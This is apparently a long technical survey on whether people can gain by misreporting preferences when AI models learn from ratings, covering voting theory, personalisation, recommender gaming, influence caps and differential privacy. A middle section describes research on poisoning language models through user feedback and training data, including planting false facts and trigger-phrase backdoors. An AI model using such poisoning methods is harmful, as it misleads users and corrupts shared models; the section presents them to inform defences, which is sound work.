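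Researchers often assume instead that satisfaction is a weighted sum of features, as in the earlier example with two labelers. This assumption alone does not remove the problem, because Kleine Buening and colleagues make it in their proof. Wojtowicz and colleagues also make it, but find many strategyproof rules, including a majority vote on each prompt. The two results are compatible because they concern different choices. The example of Kleine Buening and colleagues has one prompt with many possible answers. In the model of Wojtowicz and colleagues, each prompt has exactly two, and the votes on one prompt do not affect the others, so nobody can gain on one prompt by lying about another.

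Open-ended chat fits this second model poorly, because a prompt has countless possible answers and a shared reward model generalizes from one prompt to others. A system that only chooses between two candidates, such as two patients who need the same kidney, comes much closer. A designer therefore has to check whether the choices can be separated before relying on the escape.

Even where the bound applies, it describes only the worst case. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship can lose almost all of the best possible social welfare if a few people care strongly about something that most others mildly oppose. When they tested one on people's real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems, it lost only a limited share of that welfare, because this pattern did not arise in the data.

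### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows only that someone can gain by lying in at least one situation. A rule that rewards lying in one situation out of a million counts as manipulable, just like a rule that rewards it every day, although later quantitative versions estimate how common such situations must be.

Lederer measures how much a voter can gain by lying. The measure is the number of pairs of options on which the final ranking matches the voter's true preferences after a lie, divided by the number after an honest report. For Borda and other rules that award points by position, this ratio has no upper limit, because a voter who would get no agreement by reporting honestly can get some by lying. For the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees with voters on the fewest pairs, the worst-case ratio with ten options is between 35 and 45. A rule that orders options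 by the worst place any voter gives them lowers the worst case to 8, but it lets one voter sink an option by ranking it last.

A profitable lie may also be hard to find. Menton and Singh survey voting systems in which computing the winner is easy but finding a successful lie for a small group is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. This protection is weak, because NP-hardness describes only the worst cases, and ordinary ones may be easy.

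People who find an opportunity to gain by misreporting may not take it. According to Dietrich and List, this depends on how much people know about others' judgments and whether they care about being truthful as well as about the outcome. Menton and Singh recall that Jean-Charles de Borda answered critics of the Borda count by saying, "My scheme is only intended for honest men." Assuming honesty may be reasonable for a small panel of colleagues, but a company that takes ratings from millions of strangers can't rely on it.

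### What each remedy gives up

Since the conditions lead to dictatorship when they all hold, every practical remedy has to drop at least one of them.

| Remedy | Condition it gives up | What it requires or costs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models for different people | One outcome for everyone | Works only for behaviour that people need not share |
| Votes on separate two-way questions | Three or more options at once | The questions must not constrain each other |
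| Medians | Any ranking allowed | Options must lie on a scale, or on several independent ones |
| Following a randomly drawn labeler | No chance | May sacrifice a minority's strong interests |
| VCG payments, which charge people for the loss their reports cause others | No money | People must be able to value outcomes in money |
| Limits on what a lie can gain | Exact strategyproofness | Some reason to lie remains |

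VCG payments can maximise social welfare exactly, as Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen note, but only if everyone's satisfaction can be measured in money and added up. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) uses the last remedy in the table, proposing a training method that limits how much a group can increase the frequency of its favourite answer by misreporting.

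## Deciding what must be shared, and whether personalisation removes the incentive

A designer should first ask which behaviours need a rule for combining people's reports. If everyone can set the length of their own answers, the system never has to weigh one person's report about length against another's, and the impossibility theorems do not apply.

Personalisation also seems to remove the reason to lie. Suppose that person i's assistant learns only from i's own reports and adopts the behaviour that best suits the preferences i reported. Write f_i for this procedure and m for any behaviour the assistant could adopt. Then, for every false report D′_i,

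u_i(f_i(D_i)) = max over m of u_i(m) ≥ u_i(f_i(D′_i))

An honest report already gets person i the best available behaviour, so lying can only make the assistant worse for them. Each assistant follows a dictatorial rule, but this is harmless because each person dictates only how their own assistant behaves.

Gârbacea (2026) argues more broadly, in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, that averaging serves an "average user" who may not exist. If 60% of labelers prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, pooled training produces a direct model. Someone in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a model that is wrong on all three. Separate settings help such people without taking anything from the majority. On LaMP, a benchmark of personalised language tasks, personalised models beat ordinary ones by 15–30%. Gârbacea considers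 the extra computation manageable, because each user needs only a small add-on to a common model, and one graphics processor can serve thousands of these add-ons. An and Du list a related defence against manipulation, which is to model people's differences explicitly so that an attacker can no longer exploit the average.

Competition may push providers the same way. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) models several providers who can each tailor an assistant to each user. If a user were poorly served, some provider could profit by offering them something better. So when no provider can gain by changing its offer, every user does nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned provider that had only the information all the providers share. The result assumes that some weighted mix of the providers' interests comes close to each user's. It leaves open whether users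 will report honestly.

The proof that people do best by reporting honestly is short because it makes strong assumptions, all of which real systems break. Each person's reports must affect only their own assistant. People must not care how other people's assistants behave, and reporting itself must have no downside for them.

### Parts that people still share

Personal assistants usually sit on a common base model, and new users get its default behaviour until the system has learned something about them. Safety limits apply to everyone, as do limits on behaviour that affects outsiders, such as helping a user to harass a neighbour. Gârbacea accepts this and calls for "bounded personalization", in which style adapts to the user but accuracy and safety do not. Bounded personalization is also a reply to critics who fear that nobody could audit or regulate billions of assistants that all behave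 differently. But someone has to decide what the common core contains, and if many people have a say, they can still gain by misreporting their preferences.

Personal feedback can also be used in shared training. Pressing thumbs down may look like an instruction to one's own assistant, but OpenAI also trains its common models on those clicks. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) notes that chat apps continuously collect ratings, requests for a new answer and follow-up corrections. People who give feedback repeatedly have more room to misreport than people asked once, because they can try to gain influence over time. Their tastes may also change, so a platform can't easily tell a false report from a change of mind.

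Some methods of personalisation share more than their name suggests. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, give each labeler i a private list of weights, θ_i, but use one learned description of answers, ψ, for everybody. Labeler i's score for an answer is

r_i(answer) = θ_i · ψ(answer)

which is a weighted sum of features, as in the earlier example with two labelers, with ψ supplying the features. Everyone's comparisons train ψ. This saves a lot of data. Suppose the raw description of an answer has 1,000 numbers and there are 1,000 labelers. Fully separate models would need a million weights. If ψ condenses the description into 10 features by weighted sums, the system needs only 10,000 numbers for ψ and 10,000 private weights. A new user has to supply only enough comparisons to fit 10 weights. The drawback is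 that false comparisons from one labeler can affect which features the system notices for everyone.

Park and colleagues also describe a version that sorts labelers into groups and trains one model per group. Because a group's members share a model, one of three raters can again gain by reporting 0 instead of 3 if the model averages their ratings.

Park and colleagues analyse lying only where everyone shares a single model. In their example, each labeler divides 100% between two answers according to how much they like them. The system takes the lowest share each answer received and rescales the two to total 100%. One labeler's real view is 60–40, and everyone else's is 20–80. The lowest shares are 20% and 40%, which rescale to 33–67. If the first labeler reports 87–13 instead, the lowest shares become 20% and 13%, which rescale to about 60–40, that labeler's real view. Park and colleagues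 remove the gain from lying with a payment rule. For their personalised methods, they prove how accurately the system learns from honest comparisons, but they don't prove that labelers have reason to compare honestly.

People may also care about what others see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models a recommendation service that gives each user individual suggestions, and finds that users still have reason to distort their ratings to benefit others. No user ends up worse off in that model. But someone promoting a party or a product could distort ratings in the same way without caring whether others benefit.

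### Users who game recommendation systems

Recommendation services have tailored what they show to individual users for years, so they offer evidence of how people treat a personalised system. Two studies suggest that many users behave strategically, although *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicted that users mostly would not.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player, recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657 of them. Each person listened to randomly chosen songs in two five-minute sessions, so nothing they did could change what they heard. Only the instructions varied between participants: the researchers told half that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general population's tastes. Before the second session, the researchers told one group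 that the system would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, told another that it would pay more attention to listening time, and gave a third no new information.

Participants who thought likes and dislikes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those who thought listening time mattered. The promise of personal recommendations added 3.6 ratings, 3.0 quick skips and 6.9 other clicks on the player. A wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain all of this, because nobody had mentioned the other clicks to participants.

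Much of this behaviour isn't misreporting, since someone who rates more songs because ratings count may rate every one honestly. The survey that followed has clearer cases, such as a participant who gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted to hear more punk. Others withheld likes from songs they enjoyed so that similar ones would not fill their feed. About 47% described gaming the services they normally use, 28% did not, and the rest gave unclear answers. These percentages are rough because ChatGPT sorted the answers, and its results varied widely across ten runs. Cen and colleagues did not test whether the tactics got anyone better recommendations.

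Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, surveyed 100 TikTok users in the United States. Nearly 60% said they acted to shape their feed, for example by watching the kinds of videos they wanted more of. One participant with a keen interest in religion kept that interest off TikTok. Around 30% said they would use the app differently if it had a private mode that recorded nothing, including some who would watch things that embarrassed them. The survey is small and self-reported, and it over-represents older users.

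Haupt and colleagues also show that users can have reason to distort their behaviour even if the service wants exactly what they want. In their model, the service watches what newcomers do during a trial period, guesses what type of user each one is, and recommends videos accordingly. If a larger and a smaller group both like mainstream videos, but each also likes its own kind of video, a member of the smaller group who watches mainstream videos risks being mistaken for a member of the larger one.

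An example with numbers similar to theirs shows when a member gains by avoiding this. Suppose the service assigns people to the larger group if they watch a mainstream video and none of the smaller group's own. During a short trial, an honest member of the smaller group watches on average 0.3 mainstream videos and 0.3 of the group's own, each worth 1 point to them. If the two counts follow independent Poisson distributions, the chance of a wrong guess is 19%. A wrong guess loses the member 1.8 points in later recommendations, so the expected loss is 0.35 points. This is more than the 0.3 points that the mainstream videos bring, so the member does better to skip them all during the trial, despite liking them.

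The short proof fails here because people watch videos for enjoyment, while the service also treats their viewing as a report of their preferences. The service also learns what the smaller group likes from that group's members, so each member who acts out a stereotype makes it misjudge the rest. Haupt and colleagues suggest that the service could ignore mainstream viewing and tell users so, assume that small groups are larger than the data suggest, or choose more revealing videos for the trial. They also point out that explicit feedback, such as a button for seeing less of something, doesn't force users to give up videos they enjoy. By the same reasoning, an AI assistant avoids much of the problem if it lets users state their settings directly instead of inferring them from behaviour.

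Direct settings don't help people who want to hide something. Gârbacea notes that systems can infer political views, health conditions and sexual orientation from seemingly innocent preferences about style and content. A user who knows this may accept a less suitable assistant in exchange for privacy.

### One person's reports, used twice

Suppose three colleagues share a company's assistant. Each reports twenty times, on a scale from 0 to 10, how cautious an answer should have been. Ten of each person's reports train a private layer that controls their own chats. The other ten go into an average that sets the caution of answers to customers. The first colleague wants a caution level of 3 in both places and cares about them equally, while the other two want 6 and report honestly.

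| First colleague's reports | Own chats | Customer answers | Total distance from 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 every time | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 in the private half, 0 in the shared half | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 0 every time | 0 | 4 | 4 |

If the first colleague knows which reports the system uses for what, they have a reason to be honest only in the half used for their own chats. If the system splits the reports at random and doesn't reveal the split, the colleague has to report the same way throughout. Each point of exaggeration then moves their own chats a full point away from what they want, and moves the answers to customers only a third of a point towards it. Exaggerating benefits only someone who cares more than three times as much about the customer answers as about their own chats. With k people, the threshold is k times.

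A company can announce the random split and keep only each report's assignment secret. But the protection fails if users can tell from the question how their answer will be used. It also doesn't work on someone who opens a second account just to give feedback, because that person has no chats on that account that false feedback could make worse.

The incentives change again if the private and shared models influence each other. Many systems pull private models towards the shared one so that people who have given little feedback still get sensible behaviour. If each colleague's chats used the midpoint between their private setting and the shared setting of 5, the first colleague, who wants 3, would get 4 by reporting honestly and 3 by claiming in the private reports to want 1. This lie harms nobody while the private reports stay private, but it distorts the shared model if the company later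 trains that model on them.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, study a general version in which each user's data train both a private model and the shared one, with a penalty for the distance between the two. For some simple kinds of model, they prove that a user who supplies enough honest data gets the private model they want, whatever the others report. This guarantee does not extend to the shared model, which is the average of the private models under the common squared-distance penalty. A single user can therefore move it to a chosen target with fabricated data. Doing so spoils that user's private model, but this won't deter someone who wants only to influence others.

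*Strategyproof Learning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2021) uses a different penalty, which caps how hard each user can pull the shared model in any direction. The result is strategyproof if the system can learn each of the model's parameters independently of the others. Otherwise, strategyproofness is not guaranteed in general, but with very many users, a lie can reduce the distance between the shared model and the liar's ideal only by a limited proportion.

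### Sorting a behaviour into private or common

Four questions settle most cases.

1. Does the behaviour affect anyone besides the user? If so, it is common.
2. Do reports about it train anything that other people use? If so, the designer should stop that flow or treat the reports as shared.
3. Does the system infer a user's setting from other people's data? If so, the designer should check the method for rewards to lying, as for any rule that combines reports.
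4. Could honesty cost the user something, such as enjoyment or privacy? If so, the behaviour can stay private, but the system should offer direct settings, a way to reset them and a mode that records nothing.

The table applies these questions to behaviours that Gârbacea sorts in a similar way, and adds two more, emails and defaults.

| Behaviour | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Length, tone, format, technical level | Private | Only the user has to live with the choice |
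| Emails that the assistant sends for the user | Private style within common limits | The recipient did not choose the settings |
| Political, moral and emotionally charged topics | Private with safeguards | Answers that always agree with the user may entrench harmful views |
| Factual accuracy and safety information | Common | Errors can spread to other people or endanger them |
| Help with harming others | Common | The victim has no say in the user's settings |
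| Defaults for new users | Common | New users have not yet chosen anything |

Gârbacea proposes drawing the boundary between shared and personalised settings through open deliberation that people can contest, much as legal systems settle rules among people with different values. The boundary then becomes a shared decision, which people can also try to influence by misreporting. For example, someone who dislikes how other people's assistants discuss religion can gain by claiming that it harms outsiders, because a shared setting would give them a say in it.

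## Estimating and limiting how far one person's reports can move a model

When a behaviour has to be the same for everyone, a designer might hope that the size of the crowd makes lying pointless. Suppose a million people vote on which of two answers a model should give, and one more person wonders whether their own vote will matter. It decides the result only if the other votes tie exactly. If each of n other voters is equally likely to choose either answer, the chance of a tie is

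P(tie) = C(n, n/2) / 2^n ≈ √(2 / (πn))

where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to pick half of the voters. With a million voters it is about 0.0008. If each voter instead has a 51% chance of choosing the first answer, the chance of a tie falls to about 1 in 10^90.

| Other voters | Chance of a tie at 50–50 | Chance of a tie at 51–49 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 25% |
| 100 | 8.0% | 7.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 0.1% |
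| 1,000,000 | 0.08% | Practically zero |

People rarely know the split so exactly. Someone who thinks support for the first answer is equally likely to be anywhere from 45% to 55% should put the chance of a tie among a million voters at about 1 in 100,000.

A majority vote between two answers gives nobody a reason to lie. With three or more answers, a false vote can benefit the voter, but only if the race is close enough for one vote to change the winner. Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) note in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* that under plurality voting, in which each person names one favourite, the share of elections that a single voter can manipulate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of voters. If voters rank three answers at random and ties are broken alphabetically, at least one voter can gain by lying in roughly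 15% of elections with 100 voters and 0.15% of elections with a million.

### Strategyproof in the large

Azevedo and Budish (2016), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, call a rule strategyproof in the large if the most a person can expect to gain by lying shrinks to zero as the number of participants grows. The others' reports must be independent draws from one distribution that gives every possible report some chance of appearing. The person may know that distribution but not the actual reports.

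An auction of many identical items fails the test if winners pay what they bid, because a bidder saves money by bidding just above the expected cut-off price, however many rivals there are. It passes if all winners pay the same cut-off price, because a low bid then helps only by lowering that price, and one bidder among thousands can hardly do that. Azevedo and Budish find that the rules under which researchers have documented harmful misreporting in real markets also fail the test. In 2013 the Wharton business school replaced a method of allocating courses that fails the test with one that passes, and told its students not to strategise because "you are only one of 1600 students".

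A shared model passes the test almost automatically if everyone gets the same outcome and the rule treats all reports alike. One report among very many then has almost no effect on the outcome, so no one can gain much by lying. The test is more useful where a report also changes how the system treats the person who made it. In the recommendation service example, members of a smaller group gained by avoiding mainstream videos because the service then guessed their type correctly, and they would still gain if the service had a million more users.

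### How rare successful lies can be

Successful lies become rarer in larger elections, but there is a limit to how rare a voting rule can make them. Friedgut and colleagues draw everyone's ranking of three answers at random, replace one voter's ranking with a random false one, and consider the chance that this voter gains. For any rule that is far from dictatorial and gives all three answers a real chance of winning, the sum of these chances over all voters stays above a positive constant, however many voters there are. The average voter's chance therefore cannot shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of voters.

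Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, proved a similar result for four or more answers, provided that the rule treats the answers alike. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed that condition. They show that the share of elections in which someone can gain by lying is at least

δ^15 / (10^39 · n^67 · m^166)

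for n voters and m answers, where δ is the smallest share of elections whose winner one would have to change to make the rule strategyproof.

With five voters and three answers, the guaranteed minimum chance that a random lie succeeds is below 1 in 10^165, even though Borda is easy to exploit in elections of that size. The minimum is therefore almost useless for estimating how often lies succeed in practice. Mossel and Rácz did not try to find the best constants. They wanted to show that the minimum falls only as a power of the numbers of voters and answers, so a computer trying random lies would not need an astronomically long search as elections grow. These theorems all assume that every ranking is equally likely. Real opinion is usually lopsided, which makes close races rarer, but a designer cannot count on that for the most contested questions, where people have the strongest reasons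 to lie.

### Planting a claim through user feedback

The voting results treat each question separately, but a trained model generalises from one item to others. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single user could change a model's factual claims using only prompts and ratings. Their simulated attacker prompted the model so that it sometimes made a false statement, and upvoted those answers. They then trained models with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 items of feedback, 10% of them from the attacker and the rest ordinary ratings on other subjects.

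One planted falsehood was that an invented animal existed. In questions with two options, the main model chose this falsehood over the truth 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only overall quality would have missed the problem.

Diluting the bad items did little to help. In a test with false financial news, 100 bad items among 10,000 clean ones led the model to choose the falsehood 73% of the time, compared with 34% when there were no bad items. The baseline was already 34% because a small model often guesses wrongly about such news. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the bad items all push the model in one direction, while the clean ones are about other things and don't counteract them.

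The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. For the invented animal and the financial news, the models went back to their original answers in tests with up to 5,000 items, up to 40% of them bad. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 items were bad, only 16% of answers repeated the falsehood. The exception was insecure code. After training on the standard mix of 2,000 items, the model wrote the insecure pattern in 60% of its solutions, perhaps because it is easier to make an existing habit more common than to teach a new fact. A second training method, direct preference optimisation, had much smaller effects, about 11% in two-way questions and 5% in open answers. Hillel and colleagues used open models, and commercial services may have safeguards that stop such an attack.

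Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found a similar pattern in pretraining. They planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish only when the input contained a certain phrase. About 250 bad documents were enough for every model they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were not. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text. When they fine-tuned an already trained model to obey harmful requests containing a trigger phrase, success again depended mainly on the number of bad examples and hardly on the amount of clean data.

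These attackers wrote the training examples themselves, but people who only rate answers cannot do that. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened one of the backdoors. The AI company Anthropic, whose researchers took part, limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. Still, a designer who assumes that one person's influence equals their share of the data could be badly wrong.

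Untargeted damage takes far more bad data. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had to corrupt between a sixth and a third of reward models' training labels to halve the strength of the reward signal. The usual accuracy measure barely changed, so it would not have revealed this damage either.

### The crowd that counts

Dilution depends on how many people report on the same question. A company may have a million users, but if only ten others have rated answers about a particular medicine, the first row of the table above applies. If each of those ten is equally likely to rate either way, one more rating has about a 25% chance of deciding the majority. For a claim that nobody else has rated, such as the existence of an invented animal, all the ratings come from the attacker.

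Majorities on single questions can be fragile even without an attacker. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent labelers from two training datasets, which reversed the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Many of those verdicts probably rested on few people or narrow margins.

A useful measure is the number of different people who reported on a subject, along with the most items any one of them supplied. Counting people per prompt would be too strict, because a reward model also learns from similar prompts. For each of the accounts with the most items on a subject, the developer can train two small copies of the model, one with the account's reports and one without, and compare their answers on that subject. The comparison should include both two-way and open questions, because Hillel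 and colleagues found very different effects in the two.

### Groups that act together

People who act together combine their small individual chances of changing the result. Suppose a million people each choose between two answers by tossing a coin. The winner's lead is typically about 1,000 votes, the square root of a million. If 100 more people all vote for one answer, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 54%. A bloc of 1,000 raises it to 84%, and a bloc of 2,000 raises it to 98%, though 2,000 is only 0.2% of a million.

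Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, prove a similar result for nearly all common voting rules with any fixed number of options. A group much smaller than √n can almost never change the winner, and a group much larger than √n can almost always elect whichever option it wants. Between these sizes, the group's power grows smoothly. *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010) reports simulations of single transferable voting, which is the same as instant runoff when there is one winner. A group of about √n people who all cast the same vote could elect a randomly chosen candidate about half the time. Instant runoff did well against single tactical voters in tests by Holliday and colleagues, but groups can still manipulate it.

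The square-root rule assumes independent votes and options that all have a real chance of winning. If opinion is split 51 to 49 among a million people, the lead is about 20,000 votes, and a bloc has to be at least that large to overturn it. *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (2025) finds a similar threshold for plurality voting in very large elections. Plurality resists manipulation by groups only when opinion is concentrated above a critical level. A designer can therefore compare the margin on each question with the size of the largest group likely to organise around that question.

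### Caps and clipping

A designer can also limit each person's influence directly, most simply by capping how much one person's reports count. In the first experiment by Hillel and colleagues, the attacker supplied 200 of 2,000 items. If the other 1,800 came from 1,800 different people and the system gave every person a total weight of 1, the attacker's share of the total weight would fall from 10% to about 0.06%.

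A cap on the number of items per person and subject is safer, because the number of bad items may matter more than their share. If the system accepts at most five, supplying the 100 items that planted the false news takes at least 20 people, or one person with 20 accounts, so any cap relies on the system's ability to tell people apart. Caps help less with paid labelers because there are few of them. With 40 labelers, one person's share can fall below one in 40 only if someone else's rises above it.

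Clipping limits the strength of a report. In the earlier example of the rhyming answer, capping every weight at 0.1 leaves the ten honest labelers' reports unchanged but lowers the rhyming answer's total from about 1 to 0.1, so the thorough answer wins with its total of about 1. In training, a developer can also limit each person's pull on the model, meaning the combined change to its parameters that the person's items would produce, by shortening any pull that exceeds a set length. The penalty in Farhadkhani and colleagues' work on strategyproof learning has a similar effect.

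Clipping also limits how strong a preference honest people with a lot at stake can report. In the admissions example, the students who need to hear about the Pell Grant could no longer report that it matters ten times as much to them as to others.

Someone who repeatedly sends feedback can watch how the model changes and adjust their reports. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, calculate the most damage such a person can do to a system that keeps learning. They study two defences: adding random noise and pulling the model back towards a default at each step.

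The second defence limits an attacker's influence but can make the estimate less accurate. Suppose a system keeps a running average of ratings from 0 to 10, honest ratings average 6, and 1% of the ratings come from an attacker who can adapt them freely. The attacker can raise the long-run average to at most 6.04. If the system pulls the estimate towards a default of 0 as strongly as the ratings pull it towards their own average, the attacker can raise it by only 0.02 instead of 0.04, but the honest estimate falls from 6 to 3. Bose and colleagues therefore choose the strength of the defence by weighing accuracy without an attacker against the worst case with one. They have calculated these worst-case limits only for averages and simple linear classifiers, which are much simpler than a language model.

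### Differential privacy as a limit on lying

Computer scientists developed differential privacy to keep published statistics from revealing anyone's personal data. It requires that changing one person's data barely changes the probability of any outcome. McSherry and Talwar showed in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007) that the same property leaves people little reason to lie.

Pai and Roth (2013), in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, give a definition that makes the connection plain. A rule f is ε-differentially private if, for any measure of satisfaction u that is never negative, and for any two reports D_i and D′_i from one person,

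average of u(f(D′_i, D_others)) ≤ exp(ε) × average of u(f(D_i, D_others))

Here ε limits a ratio, whereas in the definition of an approximately strategyproof rule it limited the gain itself. If ε is 0.01, lying can multiply a person's expected satisfaction by at most exp(0.01), or about 1.01. If satisfaction is measured from 0 to 1, lying therefore gains the person at most about 0.01.

A private rule must choose partly at random. One such rule, the exponential mechanism, gives options with higher scores a higher probability of being chosen. With two options, each scored by its number of votes, and ε = 0.01, the odds in favour of the leading option are exp(0.005 × its lead in votes). If one person switches sides, the lead changes by 2 votes and the odds change by a factor of about 1.01.

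The protection extends to groups, but it weakens quickly as they grow. For k people acting together, the limit becomes exp(kε).

| People acting together | Largest possible increase in expected satisfaction, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 100 | 2.7 times as high |
| 500 | 148 times as high, so no real limit |

These are upper bounds, and a group may achieve much less. Pai and Roth point out that an ordinary strategyproof rule may offer no protection against groups.

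The same arithmetic applies when one person supplies many reports. If a developer sets ε = 0.01 per label and a labeler supplies 200 labels, the limit for that labeler is a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4. The developer therefore has to set ε for everything a person submits, not for each label. ε also adds up over repeated updates. If a model learns from everyone's reports once a month, with ε = 0.01 each time, the limit after a year is a factor of exp(0.12), an increase of about 13%.

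### When honesty gains no more than lying

Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, object that under a rule that limits each person's influence, every report, honest or not, is about as good for the person as any other. Lying can even be slightly better whatever others report.

Suppose the exponential mechanism chooses between two answers by adding up everyone's ratings, each from 0 to 10. Someone who honestly rates the answers 6 and 5 always makes their favourite a little more likely by reporting 10 and 0, whatever the others do. This raises the odds by less than half a percent, but lying has no downside for them. If everyone does this, the totals show only how many people prefer each answer, and the designer can't tell how strongly they prefer it, which the ratings were supposed to measure.

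One reply is that many people would not bother to lie for so little. Nissim and colleagues offer a firmer reply, which is to ensure that a false report occasionally leaves the person worse off. In their example, a government can fund two of three retraining programmes, and each candidate then attends the funded one they prefer. A candidate values their first choice at 3, their second at 2 and their third at 1. They might falsely rank their second choice last so that the government funds their first.

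The government usually chooses the pair with a private rule. With a small probability, it instead picks a pair by lottery and assigns each person to the programme in that pair that they ranked higher. A false ranking reverses the order of at least one pair of programmes. If the lottery picks that pair, which happens at least one time in three, the person who lied gets the programme they like less and loses at least 1 point. With ε = 0.01, a person can gain at most about 0.02 points by lying to the private rule, so running the lottery 6% of the time is enough to make honesty the best choice. In a larger population, each person's ranking matters less, so the government can set ε lower and run the lottery less often.

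Pai and Roth describe a related remedy, which is to hold people to their reports. In an auction of software copies, the seller can pick the price with a private rule and then sell a copy to every buyer who claimed to value it at that price or more. A buyer who exaggerated may have to overpay. An AI provider could similarly use each person's ratings to set both the shared model and that person's own assistant, as in the example of three colleagues who share a company's assistant. This only works for behaviour that can differ between people.

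Other replies change the assumptions. Leung and Lui (2012), in *Bayesian Mechanism Design with Efficiency, Privacy, and Approximate Truthfulness*, assume that everyone's preferences come from a common distribution. They find rules that maximise social welfare without payments, protect privacy and are approximately truthful. In a modified version of their model, honesty is exactly optimal. *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (2011) describes work by Xiao that combines exact truthfulness with differential privacy. Because that privacy protection is imperfect, people who worry about their privacy may still lose more from an honest report than they gain.

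### What the limits cost

A private rule needs more data to reach the same decision. If 600 of 1,000 people prefer one of two answers, a majority vote always picks that answer. The exponential mechanism with ε = 0.01 picks it 73% of the time, and needs about 4,600 people with the same 60–40 split to reach 99%. Halving ε doubles the number of people required.

With more options, the rule can miss the best one by a wider margin. McSherry and Talwar's guarantee, as Pai and Roth state it, is that with probability 1 − β the chosen option's score is at most (2/ε) × ln(number of options/β) below the best score, if one person can change any score by at most 1. For ten options, a 95% guarantee and ε = 0.01, this allows a shortfall of up to about 1,060 votes. That is about 0.1% of a million votes, but more than all the votes of a 1,000-person panel, so the guarantee is useless for the panel.

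The rule disadvantages small groups most, because it limits honest groups as strictly as dishonest ones. Suppose 100 blind users report that their screen-reading software cannot handle the tables in a model's answers, and that without their reports the rule would choose a readable layout with 1% probability. With ε = 0.01, their reports can raise that probability to at most 2.7%, however strongly they feel. If the layout can differ between users, a personal setting solves the problem. Otherwise the designer can hold a separate vote among the people affected, with a larger ε, but must then check who belongs to the group, since others would gain from claiming to be in it.

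## Using medians to make exaggeration useless

Five people share an assistant and must decide how blunt it should be, from 0 (very gentle) to 10 (brutal). Their ideal levels are 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8. If the system uses the mean, honest reports give 5.2. The person at 8 can raise this to 5.6 by reporting 10, and the person at 2 has a similar reason to report 0. The caps and privacy rules in the previous section would reduce these gains, but using the median, which is the middle report, removes them.

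If everyone reports honestly, the median is 5. The person at 8 can report anything from 5 to 10 without changing it. A report below 5 lowers it, to 4 at the lowest, which is further from 8. The people at 2 and 4 can only raise it, to 7 at the highest, and that moves it away from their ideals. The person at 5 already has their ideal. So nobody can move the median towards their own ideal.

This argument assumes single-peaked preferences, which means that each person has an ideal level and, on either side of it, likes levels less the further they are from it. The definition doesn't compare levels on opposite sides of the ideal, so someone whose ideal is 5 may prefer 9 to 4.

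The median can reward misreporting if the assumption is false. Suppose the person at 8 hates half-measures and prefers 4 to 5. If they report 0, the reports become 0, 2, 4, 5 and 7, and the median drops from 5 to 4.

With single-peaked preferences, the median also resists manipulation by groups. To raise it above 5, at least one of the people at 2, 4 and 5 would have to report more than 5, and that person would be worse off. The people at 7 and 8 therefore gain nothing by coordinating their exaggeration. Fake accounts can still manipulate the median, because two extra reports of 10 would move it to 7.

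When the number of reports is even, software usually averages the two middle ones, which can let people gain by exaggerating. With ideals of 2, 4, 7 and 8, the result is 5.5, and the person at 7 can raise it to 6 by reporting 8. Designers can prevent this by using a fixed rule to pick one of the two middle reports. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026) always uses the lower one.

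### Moulin's fixed ballots

The median belongs to a larger family of rules, which Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, described completely. Suppose n people with single-peaked preferences each report their ideal point. Moulin considers rules that treat everyone alike and are efficient, meaning that they never pick a level when everyone would prefer some other one. Such a rule is strategyproof exactly when it has the form

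result = median of (x_1, …, x_n, a_1, …, a_(n−1))

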